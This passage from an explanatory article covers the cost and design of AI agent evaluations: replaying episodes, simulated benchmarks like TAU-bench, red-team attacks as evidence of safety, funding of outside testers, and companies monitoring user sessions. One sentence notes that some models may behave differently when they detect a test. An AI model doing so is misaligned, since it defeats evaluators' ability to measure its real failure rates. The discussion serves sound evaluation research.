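A tester can also restart a recorded episode just before a risky moment. Suppose the agent gets a chance to delete the wrong folder at call 91 of the 100-call session priced earlier. On Claude Fable 5.2, replaying the last ten calls costs about 40 cents if the history stays in the cache, compared with $3.36 for the whole session. Three thousand replays would cost about $1,200 instead of $10,000. The program has to restore the files and databases to their earlier state each time, which isn't possible for a live website. The replays also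 measure only the chance of a mistake in that one situation. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the tester also needs to know how often agents get into that situation, which the replays can't show, since a new model might never have taken the 90 steps that led there.

Simulated tools let an agent issue thousands of refunds without costing an airline anything. TAU-bench simulates both the customer and the airline's database, which is partly why its tasks are cheap to run. Rabanser and colleagues could also make tools fail on purpose, with a probability of 20%, to see how agents coped. But a simulation can be wrong, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and the agents' accuracy rose. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version.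 Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues for adding longer, more realistic tests in which people closely study what the agent did. One of its examples is a single task, writing a C compiler. Such a test can reveal an ability that benchmarks miss, but one run isn't enough to measure how often the agent fails.

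A well-designed attack may help more in testing for rare failures than any of these savings. In an example from Kaur, an attack makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. In a test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, withstanding this attack once is as much evidence of safety as answering about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts without a failure. But those two percentages are hard to know, and if the attack also makes a safe model fail 90% of the time, withstanding it is no evidence of safety.

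### Who can pay

For a large AI company, $39,000 is a small expense. At the rate in OpenAI's November report, 16 typical OpenAI researchers use about that much inference in a day. According to Hugging Face, universities, journalists and even government institutes often run out of money before they have tested everything they want to. A single run of the GAIA benchmark has cost as much as $2,829, which can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget.

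Some outside testers get help. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues free credits for its models, and OpenAI and Google both provided free credits for the reliability study. Foundations including Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving also fund the work. Anthropic gave AISI access to two versions of Claude Mythos Preview for testing.

Credits cover only part of the cost and can influence which models get tested. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Anthropic, which makes that model, isn't among the companies they thank for credits. Testers who depend on a company's credits may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass it, although nothing suggests this happened here. A public fund that paid for tests of every major model would avoid both problems.

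Testers could also save money by not repeating each other's runs. Hugging Face points out that companies, academics and auditors often do this because most publish only a final score. It supports a shared format for complete results, which would let later groups spend their money on new tasks. Old logs become less useful with each new model, but testers can still use them to find tasks with faulty grading.

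The companies have a much larger source of evidence in their users' sessions. A provider with a million agent sessions a day handles 3,000 in about four minutes. If its monitors can detect failures, it can measure failure rates that no outside tester could afford to measure, though only after users have been exposed to the risk.
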